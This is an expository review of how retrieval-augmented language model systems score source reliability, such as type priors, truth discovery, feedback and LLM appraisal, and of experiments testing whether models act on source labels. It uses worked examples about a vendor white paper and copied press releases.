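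Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the description the false system needs. He now offers compression as an interpretation of the results, without direct evidence that it causes them. Whether the model can predict which error will appear seems to matter more. When a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, the correct answer's share fell to about 43%. Krestnikov could not tell whether the model had shifted towards the errors or just become less confident in the correct answer. He makes no claims about commercial models.

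A model with no preference for truth may still give the right answer when the errors in its training data differ from one another, because it often outputs the most probable answer and the wrong answers split the remaining probability among them. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. The effect of a consistent error also grows quickly as the error becomes more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

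### One claim in many white papers

Suppose five independent evaluations find that products like Corvane's reduce breaches by 10%, and fifteen vendors publish white papers with larger figures. If each vendor invents a different number, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the 10% figure a probability of $5/20 = 25\%$ and each of the others 5%, so its most likely answer is correct. If the same fifteen papers all repeat Corvane's figure of 40%, that figure gets a probability of 75% and the model will probably give it to users.

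This is a simplification, since real training data would include other relevant text, such as national breach statistics that don't fit a 40% fall. But none of the mechanisms in this section clearly prevents the problem. Removing near-copies won't catch reworded claims. The papers are formal in style, and the figure is plausible. A model that learns to trust sources that agree with most of its data could even come to trust the vendors more and the evaluators less, because the vendors agree with each other.

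Labelling each paper with its web address wouldn't solve this either, because fifteen different addresses wouldn't show that all the figures come from one survey of 200 customers. A developer would need to trace each figure back to its source before training and record its evidence lineage, the path from the original observation to the reports that repeat it. Tracing is difficult when a white paper gives a number without a reference.

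## How can a retrieval system score the reliability of a source?

A retrieved document has an address, and often a publisher and a date, so a retrieval system can score its source even if the language model learned nothing about that source in training. The score can depend on the type of publisher, how often the source has been right before, or a language model's assessment of the document itself. Most of the recent tests use small or artificial collections, so they show more about how each score behaves than about how well it would work on real grey literature.

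### A fixed score for each type of source

The simplest method is a reliability prior based on source type. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the similarity between a query $q$ and a document $d$ by a number $\lambda$ for the document's source type $s_d$:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

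They chose the numbers by judgement and don't claim that they are the best ones. The last column is worked out from the formula.

| Source type | Prior | Score at a similarity of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewed | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.28 |
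| AI-generated | 0.30 | 0.24 |

A white paper with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.56, so it ranks below a less relevant journal article with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.57. In general, the article ranks higher if its similarity is more than 74% of the white paper's. The prior can easily determine the order because the highest prior is more than three times the lowest, while the documents returned by a first search may be about equally similar to the query.

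The city's school meals report gets a high prior of 0.90 under this scheme, although the city was judging its own programme. But if text extraction loses the cover page and the index doesn't store the publisher, the report is classed as "unknown" and its score drops from 0.72 to 0.28. The list also has no entry for preprints or theses. A preprint would score twice as high if the designer treated it as an organisation report instead of an unknown source.

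Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents. Ten of these contained false medical claims, closely matched the topics of the test queries, and were labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". For each of ten queries, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. Across the 50 results, the number of relevant documents rose from 24 to 36 (precision rose from 0.48 to 0.72), but the number of false documents fell only from 16 to 14. False documents became less common for four queries and more common for two.

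The small fall is surprising because the penalty is so large. An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.24, and a journal article can outrank it with a similarity of just over 0.25. Perhaps the collection had too few trusted documents near each query to fill five places. The rise in precision is also hard to interpret. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon defined relevance by topic, and a prior contains no information about topic. Apart from displacing a few false documents, the prior could raise precision only if the relevant documents happened to come from the types it favoured. They used ten queries and no significance test, and they call the results exploratory.

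Milder priors improved precision much less. On four of the queries, precision was 0.50 without priors, 0.55 when the highest and lowest priors differed by 0.25, and 0.80 with the values in the table.

The defence was less effective at keeping out false documents when they carried the labels of trusted sources, and an attacker who knew about the priors could avoid the penalty completely. A system would therefore be safer if it worked out a source's type from something the publisher can't easily fake, such as a government web domain, rather than from a label in the file.

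An optional extra step multiplies the prior of each of a document's three nearest neighbours by its similarity to the document, then adds a tenth of the total to the document's own prior. This could reward imitation. If an AI-generated post closely imitates three journal articles and has a similarity of 0.80 to each, its prior rises from 0.30 to 0.53, which is higher than a blog's starting value. The step made little difference in the experiment, but it can only raise a prior.

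Developers can ask a language model how authoritative a website is instead of setting priors by hand. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests such judgements mainly against PageRank, a score based on how many pages link to a site and how prominent those pages are. Filtering by authority gave more accurate answers than the other methods tested, though on only 120 questions. PageRank can take time to reflect the authority of new sources, and it may miss expertise in a single subject, which is often the only kind a small research institute has.

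### Scores from agreement between sources

A system can also estimate reliability from what sources say. This approach, called truth discovery, relies on a circular idea: accurate sources make true claims, and claims are probably true if accurate sources make them. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied it to the web at Google. Their software extracted simple facts from web pages, such as Barack Obama's nationality. Leaving aside the steps that deal with extraction errors, the method works like this:

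1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Work out how probable each claim is, given the accuracy of the sources on either side.
3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no, that are equally likely at the start. If source $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and the sources make their errors independently, then

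$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \sum_{i \text{ says yes}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; - \sum_{i \text{ says no}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each report has a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time its source is right. A source that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one that is right half the time gets zero.

Suppose an independent evaluator with 90% accuracy reports that Corvane's product does not cut breaches by more than a quarter. Six trade websites, each with 60% accuracy, report that it does. Their combined weight is 2.43, compared with the evaluator's 2.20, so the system calculates a 56% probability that the websites are right. That would be reasonable if each website had tested the product. But if all six copied one press release from Corvane, they should count as a single report with a weight of 0.41, which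 lowers the probability to 14%.

Copying does even more damage when a claim has many possible wrong answers, as a specific figure such as Corvane's 40% does. If there are $n$ equally likely wrong answers, the weight becomes $\ln(np/(1-p))$. Dong and colleagues set $n$ to 10, which gives the evaluator 4.50 and each website 2.71, so two copies are enough to outvote the evaluator. Agreement counts as strong evidence in this formula because independent sources would rarely make the same mistake when so many are possible.

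Repeating the steps can lock in an error. For example, three vendors might give the same answers to ten yes-or-no questions while one evaluator disagrees every time. If all four start with an estimated accuracy of 0.8, the first round gives the vendors' answers a 94% probability of being correct. The vendors' estimated accuracy then rises to 0.94 and the evaluator's falls to 0.06. In the second round, the probability that the vendors' answers are correct rises above 99.99%, partly because the system now counts a "no" from the evaluator as evidence for "yes".

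Adding some answers from outside the loop can prevent this. Dong and colleagues also used Freebase, a large database of facts, to help set the starting accuracies, which roughly halved the error in their predictions. This may overstate the benefit, since they also used Freebase to evaluate the results.

The method helps small publishers because a site can score highly without being popular. Of 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9, 85 passed a manual check, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. PageRank is therefore a doubtful standard for testing a language model's judgement of sources.

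Coverage is a bigger problem. Dong and colleagues required at least five correctly extracted facts for a score, so they could score only 119 million of more than two billion pages (under 6%) and about a fifth of websites. The main finding of a grey report is also hard to express as a simple fact, because it depends on the population, the comparison and the period. A site's score may instead come from trivial facts. Twelve of the 100 high-scoring sites had too few non-trivial facts.

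### Agreement scores in RAG systems

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) replaces the extracted facts with questions. For each source, a language model answers every question using only that source's documents, or responds "I don't know". Software groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted vote. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, excluding "I don't know" responses. As in truth discovery, the system then updates the weights and votes again.

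In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no information. A simple majority vote would give the wrong answer, 2018. Weighting the votes by estimated reliability gave 2017, because the two sources for 2018 scored only 0.26 and 0.32, while the source for 2017 scored 0.89.

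Querying every source would be slow, so the system starts with the most reliable one and stops once four sources have provided relevant information. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this reduced the text processed per question from about 627,000 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The estimated reliability was 0.18 for the first politician, whose true share of correct claims was 0.17. The estimates were 0.54 for the second politician and 0.66 for the account, compared with true shares of 0.61 and 0.74. For the account, the system judged 79.5% of individual claims correctly, but calling every claim true would have been right 73.8% of the time. The system did better on the politicians, whose claims came from a fact-checking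 site. Those claims had plenty of news coverage, some of which may have repeated the fact-checkers' verdicts.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where few references exist. Much grey literature has this problem. If the school meals report is the only source for its results, there is nothing to compare them with.

### Counting origins instead of copies

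To prevent the press-release error, a system has to trace evidence back to its origin and count each original observation once. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a check on the final answer. Of these, 85 (33.2%) relied on several links that led back to the same origin, so they lacked enough independent evidence. A test that only checks whether each citation supports the claim would miss this.

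Dong and colleagues regarded copy detection across billions of pages as unsolved in 2015. The task is smaller for a single answer, because a system needs to compare only the documents it has retrieved. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to run up to six checks on an answer, including whether its support comes from at least two independent origins and whether it properly handles conflicting evidence. The model identified the exact point of failure, or that there was none, in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training. These cases were partly artificial, because the researchers rewrote the answers and sometimes added documents to create the problems they wanted to test.

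They then used this judge to train another model that writes answers. Among answers that reached the independence check, the failure rate fell from 43% to 35%, according to a separate judge. Training did not change the retrieved documents, so some answers still had no independent support to cite. In such a case, the most an assistant can do is tell the user that all its sources depend on one study.

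*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested sharply discounted exact repetitions. But trade websites often reword a press release and leave out where it came from. Republishing can add evidence, for instance if a journalist obtains Corvane's data and checks the figure. Such a report deserves more weight than a copy but less than a separate study.

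### Scores from feedback

A system can also learn which sources to prefer from whether its past answers were correct. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) give every source the same starting score and adjust it after each answer. The size of the adjustment, $f(d)$, depends on how much document $d$ contributed to the answer. One way to measure this is to remove sentences from the document and see how much the answer changes. The source's score rises by $f(d)$ if the answer was correct, falls by $f(d)$ if it was wrong, and stays the same if the model didn't use the document. The reranker then combines this score with relevance.

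The test used six sources with different amounts of deliberate damage. When all six held versions of the same documents, the smaller of two models answered 42.7% of questions correctly with source scores and 30.6% without them. It got 44.2% when none of the sources was damaged. But when the sources held different documents, the scores raised accuracy only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the system had learned to prefer the most reliable source even for questions that source didn't cover. Real publishers usually cover different subjects, so the second result is probably the better guide for grey literature.

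The score is also a running total, which favours sources that the system uses often. If each use adds a point when the source is right and subtracts one when it is wrong, a source that is right in 9 of 10 answers gains 8 points, while one that is right in 60 of 100 gains 20. A small institute could therefore rank below a much less accurate site that publishes more. Dividing the total by the number of uses would remove this advantage, although the average for a rarely used source would be very uncertain.

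The experiment used questions with known answers. Users who ask whether Corvane's product works usually don't know the answer, so their feedback may depend on whether the reply sounds convincing. Lu and colleagues keep the scores on a public blockchain so that nobody can change them secretly, which costs about one to three cents per update. The blockchain can't correct feedback that was wrong.

### Appraisal by a language model

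A language model can also fill in an appraisal form for each document, as a systematic reviewer would. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well such appraisals agree with human ones on grey literature, so the best available evidence comes from journal articles. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of GPT-4 that included grey literature, but that test covered screening and data extraction, not appraisal.

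In their own experiment, five language models applied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to studies that group people by how they change over time, for example after a trauma. For each question, the system retrieved the ten most relevant passages, and the model had to quote its evidence before answering. The researchers measured agreement with a human expert by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

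Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the model and the expert agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a set of trauma studies, kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.52. The researchers then split or clarified the ambiguous questions and dropped a few, which raised the range to between 0.42 and 0.73. Results on two other subjects were similar. Dropping questions probably accounts for part of the improvement, so the models may not have become better at the hardest judgements.

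The language models were often too generous. When asked whether a paper had plotted its results for every statistical model it tested, they tended to answer yes if they found a single plot, while the expert required one for each. A white paper that reports one favourable comparison and leaves out the others could be rated too highly for the same reason.

Good agreement on individual questions did not guarantee a good ranking. GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa on the trauma studies (0.73), but the ranking from its total scores matched the expert's least closely, with a correlation of 0.41. A retrieval system uses scores mainly to rank documents, so developers should test the ranking directly.

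*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) used a 22-item reporting checklist on rheumatology studies to compare two newer language models with human reviewers and with authors assessing their own papers. Overall agreement was 85.0%. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting, but less well on complex items. This pattern would help Corvane, whose white paper did well on the simple questions and badly on those that needed judgement.

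Human appraisers disagree with each other too, so perfect agreement with one expert is an unrealistic target. Van der Kuil and colleagues cite a comparison in which people and language models agreed on overall risk of bias 61% of the time. To interpret such a figure for grey literature, researchers would need at least two people to appraise the same reports independently.

GLiSE, the search tool described earlier, doesn't yet appraise the documents it finds. In a trial with five people, it cut the average time to find ten relevant items from 20 minutes to 2.5. Mahmoudi and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to judge the relevance of web results. Of the results it accepted, 94% were relevant, but it found only 45% of the relevant results, while the better of their own classifiers found 82%. A system that let GPT-4o filter results this way would lose more than half of the relevant ones before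 anybody had appraised their methods.

### Disagreement between documents

Some systems look for conflicts between documents before deciding which to trust. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) tracks support, uncertainty and conflict among the retrieved passages so that the system can explain why an answer is uncertain. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and uses a language model to label whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. Its two measures are the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents, and the average share of contradicting documents.

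They then had language models answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, showed them the conflicts in their answers, and asked them to answer again. The score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 82.60% to 85.03%. Telling the model to consider the evidence carefully, without conflict labels, raised the score to 83.87%, so the labels accounted for only about half of the gain.

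In a further experiment, the model first assessed how trustworthy each document was. Accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600 questions. Liu and colleagues call the result preliminary, and the difference is too small to show whether the trust assessments helped.

Better judgements of trust could still help. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After seeing the conflict labels, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents contained the false claim that chewing is illegal too. A prior based on source type might have made this worse, since the misleading documents already looked respectable.

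### Cost, cheating and unknown publishers

The methods differ most in the resources they need, how a publisher could manipulate them, and how they handle publishers new to the system. The entries below are based on the designs described above, because no experiment has compared all the methods on the same documents.

| Method | Main cost | Easiest way to cheat | An unknown publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
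| Prior by source type | Finding the type of each document | Use a better label | Gets 0.35, however good its work |
| Agreement between sources | Putting many questions to many sources | Set up several sites that agree | Gets no score until other sources cover the same claims |
| Feedback | Finding users who know the right answer | Send false feedback | Starts level with other new sources but may fall behind those with long records |
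| Language-model appraisal | Reading every document, often several times | Write for the checklist | Can be judged on its methods |

Appraising a source takes far more computation than assigning it a prior. In van der Kuil and colleagues' setup, each question came with up to 10,500 words of retrieved text, so a 21-question form could require about 220,000 words of reading for one article. A system could reuse stored answers, but it would still need to decide whether a study fits each new question. It couldn't reuse the conflict labels from Liu and colleagues this way, because they depend on the answer. Checking ten claims against ten documents takes 100 separate judgements.

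A publisher can also cheat by publishing many easy facts. Suppose 95 of the 100 claims on a vendor's site are correct addresses, dates and product names, and the other five are false claims about how well its product works. The site's accuracy is 95%, so it gets a weight of 2.94 on a yes-or-no question, which is higher than the independent evaluator's. Separate scores for each subject would reduce this problem, but each score would depend on fewer claims.

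False claims about where a text came from can mislead a language model that rates its reliability. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement, even when the text doesn't prove the claim. A white paper could therefore gain weight by falsely attributing its survey to a university. An appraisal system should check these claims against outside records, such as the university's website.

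Of these methods, only appraisal gives an unknown publisher a fair chance from its first document, but the document has to reach the appraiser. The security engineer's blog post, which reports a fair test of a product, needs a similarity score 40% higher than Corvane's white paper to make up for its lower prior. Under the feedback system, a source can't improve its score unless the system retrieves it, so a low early score may become permanent. A designer could reserve one or two of the final places for highly relevant documents with low or missing scores and have a language model appraise those in full. This would limit the extra work to a few documents per question, but it would also give false documents from unknown sites a better chance of being included.

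## Do language models act on what they know about a source?

A retrieval system can reorder documents by reliability without using the language model. But labeling each document with a score or a publisher's name helps only if the model uses the label. Researchers test whether models do this by giving them conflicting documents and checking which one the answer agrees with. Models can usually identify the better source when asked, but that judgment often has little effect on their answers.

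Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed models one passage for each side. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not raise a passage's win rate and sometimes lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating the question the text addressed raised the win rate substantially. A vendor's page that repeats customers' questions word for word could therefore influence a model's answer more than an evaluation with a long bibliography.

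The models included Llama 2 and GPT-4. Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so we can't tell whether these models would have used them. Even without them, the models' answers didn't closely track their own ratings. How convincing they rated a passage on its own had little to do with whether they sided with it over a conflicting one.

### Bad sources with clear labels

*The SMeL Test* does include web addresses. Gustaf Ahdritz and Anat Kleiman, who built it, used GPT-4o to write documents about invented US agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources. The reliable sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. The others were Reddit, the forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy writing. Because the subjects were invented, the answers could not be in the models' training data. Every prompt included an instruction to evaluate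 the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

The models did three tasks. In the first, the model received 15 irrelevant web pages and one unreliable document that answered the question, and the correct response was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the reliable document's figure. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from two documents, and a second model checked whether the summary had used the unreliable document. The table gives each model's error rate, averaged over the sources or pairs of sources.

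| Model | Repeated a lone bad source | Failed to give the reliable figure | Used the bad source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 93.4% | 19.7% | 67.5% |
| o3-mini | 98.7% | 4.2% | 36.0% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| o3 | 99.7% | 5.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 9.3% | 23.2% |

The last four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did much better when two figures conflicted. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that the reasoning models also did better at summaries, but not consistently, since o3 made more errors than GPT-4o. Some of the summary errors involved Reddit posts, which the models used between 57% and 91% of the time. These errors are less serious because a fact from Reddit may well be true. Without Reddit, the error rate falls to 48% for o3, 31% for GPT-4o and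 10% for Gemini.

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could tell good sources from bad when asked separately, though the paper gives no scores for this. They also report that models often stopped applying their own warnings about a source as their reasoning went on. In one case, Gemini began its reasoning by noting that a fan fiction story was creative writing and needed caution. It then drafted a sentence about grants, which only the story mentioned, and named the fictional grant programme in its final summary.

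In the tests with a lone source, the model could reply only with an answer or with "I don't know", so it couldn't give the figure and add that it came from an anonymous post. Refusing makes sense for fan fiction, but it would be a poor response to the city's school meals report, which may be the only source for its results. The 99.7% error rate shows that o3 doesn't refuse to use a bad source, but not whether it would warn the reader in an ordinary reply.

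Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real articles from unreliable websites with Reuters articles on the same events, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as a different colour for somebody's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, higher than its average on the invented documents. Gemini's was 24.0%, mostly because it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time. When asked to explain, it usually identified Reuters as more trustworthy but still gave no answer. The results may have been worse because both articles in a pair read like news. If so, the models had been relying partly on style when they judged the invented documents.

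### Government, newspapers and individuals

The sources a research assistant retrieves usually differ less in standing than an encyclopaedia and a fan fiction site do. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, organisations and places. Each fact appeared in a small table, which removed differences in writing style. Each table was attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, named individual or social media user.

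To separate the effect of the source from any other reason for choosing an answer, they asked each question with and without source names. If $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, the preference for the source behind $A$ is

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

For example, a model might give $A$ a probability of 50% without source names and 60% when $A$ comes from a government agency and $B$ from a social media user. Its preference for the government agency is then 10 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders.

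Overall, the models preferred government sources most, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available", so a report could have less influence if it loses its cover page during text extraction.

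Models' statements about which source is more credible did not reliably predict their behaviour. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the model's behaviour favoured the same source as its stated preference, but less strongly. In 38 combinations, a significant preference reversed between statement and behaviour.

The experiments did not include company reports, white papers, theses or preprints. We can't infer where Corvane would rank, because a company is an institution but also has something to sell. The school meals report would probably benefit from its government label, and the security engineer's blog post would probably rank near the bottom. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking their models followed, and point out that no single ranking suits every subject.

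### Repetition can outweigh the source

The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim that had extra support, and measured how far this shifted the models' preference.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| One table, with two users named above it | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
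| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |

Naming a second user made little difference, and the models still sided with the government. Printing the table twice made all 13 models side with social media, even when both copies came from one user. The second user should have counted for more than the repetition, because under the log-odds rule for combining sources, only an independent witness adds evidence.

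The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence the answer. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and kept one fixed as a teacher. They trained the other, the student, to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. If $t$ and $s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart they are, training minimises

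$$L = 0.2\,D(t_{\text{once}}, s_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\,D(t_{\text{once}}, s_{\text{twice}})$$

The first term keeps the student's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for responding to repetition. The training examples involved only newspapers and named individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users.

Before training, Gemma's answers favored government sources over social media by 3.4 points, while repetition moved them by 33.2 points, about ten times as much. After training, and with a prompt to consider credibility, the source label had slightly more effect than one repetition, at 9.1 points against 7.2. When a government agency was compared with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

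Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem in this experiment. A research assistant should probably delete duplicates, since that costs much less than retraining a model. The experiment used only exact copies, so it doesn't show whether the training would help with reworded ones.

### Knowing a source's record and using it

A label such as "government" is only a rough guide to a source's reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional cases that gave models the sources' track records instead. In one case, two sources disagree about which cabinet holds a reference binder. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight.

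In separate sessions, the model had to identify the source with the better record and choose the answer that the evidence supported. The researchers then exchanged the two records and left everything else alone. The effect of the exchange is

$$\Delta = P(B \mid B\text{'s source has the better record}) - P(B \mid A\text{'s source has the better record})$$

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, and the table shows results for six of them on the 300 most closely controlled cases. A model that ignores the records scores 0, and one that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points. The last two columns give the effect, in percentage points, of whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one.

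| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging records | Independence: combined test | Independence: direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

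GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source almost perfectly, but when the records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct, because the evidence leaves the question open. But the two versions differed only in the records, so a model whose answer never changes is not using them.

In the combined test, both sources had been right either seven times out of eight or four times out of eight, and the researchers also varied independence and the clarity of the evidence. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence. This may be less of a fault than it seems, because its choices moved by 94 points depending on whether the sources had good or poor records, so the records alone seem to have determined its choice in nearly every case. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independence, and did so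 almost as strongly when both sources had been right only half the time as when they had good records, although the log-odds rule gives sources that are right half the time zero weight.

In the simpler, direct comparison, two people passed on messages that came from either one observation or two. GPT-6 Sol moved by 42 points in this setting, so a developer can't use one test to predict how a model will treat copied evidence in general.

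Plain repetition had much less effect on most of these models than on those Schuster and colleagues tested. For example, repeating a message moved GPT-5.4 by less than 3 points. One reason could be that each message named the record it came from, which made the copying obvious. But repetition moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction.

The order of the text strongly affected some models' answers. Rearranging the paragraphs without changing any times or facts shifted Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 44 points, far more than exchanging the sources' records did. A reranker usually decides which document the model reads first, so it could influence such a model's answer even without labels, possibly in the wrong direction. In the SMeL Test, Llama 3.3 70B did better when the reliable document came first, while GPT-4o often did better when it came last.

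### Which prompt changes helped?

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models use the sources' records by inserting extra text, but no new evidence, just before the question. The table shows the effect of swapping the records under each version, across all 500 cases.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
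| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts about the sources, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record and a rule for using it | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule for the model was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and not to count repeated reports as independent or let the order of the text decide. In the two larger models, this rule increased use of the records more than restating the facts did, and arranging the facts neatly made little difference.

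Restating the facts in prose made all three models respond less to whether reports came from separate observations, by 14 to 21 points, but the structured layout recovered most of that loss. The smallest model ignored the records under every version, though the rule raised its response to separate observations from 36 to 58 points. All three models answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the question, whatever the added text.

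These results come from one family of models, and some models in that family showed no effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated each source's exact number of correct reports near the question. The effect of swapping the records rose to more than 20 points in Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B but stayed at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

### What a reliability label can achieve

A label can help a model choose between two conflicting documents, particularly if the prompt explains how to use it. The developer needs to test this on the model in question, most simply by swapping the labels on two documents and seeing whether the answer changes. The test is worth repeating after every update, because even models from the same company can differ widely. In the same test, GPT-5.4 moved by 6 points and GPT-6 Sol by 100.

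A model that always follows source labels will follow incorrect ones too. If the system rates Corvane above the engineer's blog, such a model would choose the 40% figure in Corvane's white paper over the result of the engineer's fair test. A model that ignored labels might detect that the white paper has no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying more on one kind of information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A label that describes the evidence, such as "the company's survey of its own customers, with no comparison group", would be safer than a single score.

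Labels can affect how confident a model seems without making it more accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o supporting evidence for science questions, attributed either to a reputable authority or to an individual or anonymous online post. Both versions contained the correct answer. The models stated higher confidence with the reputable source, but their accuracy did not always improve. Similarly, *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that a model rated an answer's reliability about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that it, rather than another assistant, had written the answer. The model corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

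A developer can make the model's judgement a separate step instead of relying on the model to apply it while answering. Zyskind (2026) did this in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* for a related problem, whether anyone has already studied a research question. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. That share rose to 95% when software built the answer from the model's separate judgement and from checks of the cited papers. A research assistant could similarly appraise each document in one step and, in a second, place the appraisal beside every figure taken from that document. Zyskind's experiment didn't involve source reliability, so this would need its own test.

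None of these experiments compared labelled white papers, theses, preprints and agency reports. The design of *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closer. Models read a workplace conversation in which a senior manager, an internal analyst, an outside institution and a third party give different estimates of a quantity, such as customer retention or the prevalence of a disease. If one source gives $a$, the others average $c$, and the model's own estimate is $\hat{y}$, its reliance on that source is

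$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Suppose Corvane reports a 40% reduction in breaches, other sources report an average of 10%, and the model estimates 16%. The model's reliance on Corvane is then $6/30 = 0.2$. A score of 0 would mean that its estimate equaled the other sources' average, and 1 that it equaled Corvane's figure.

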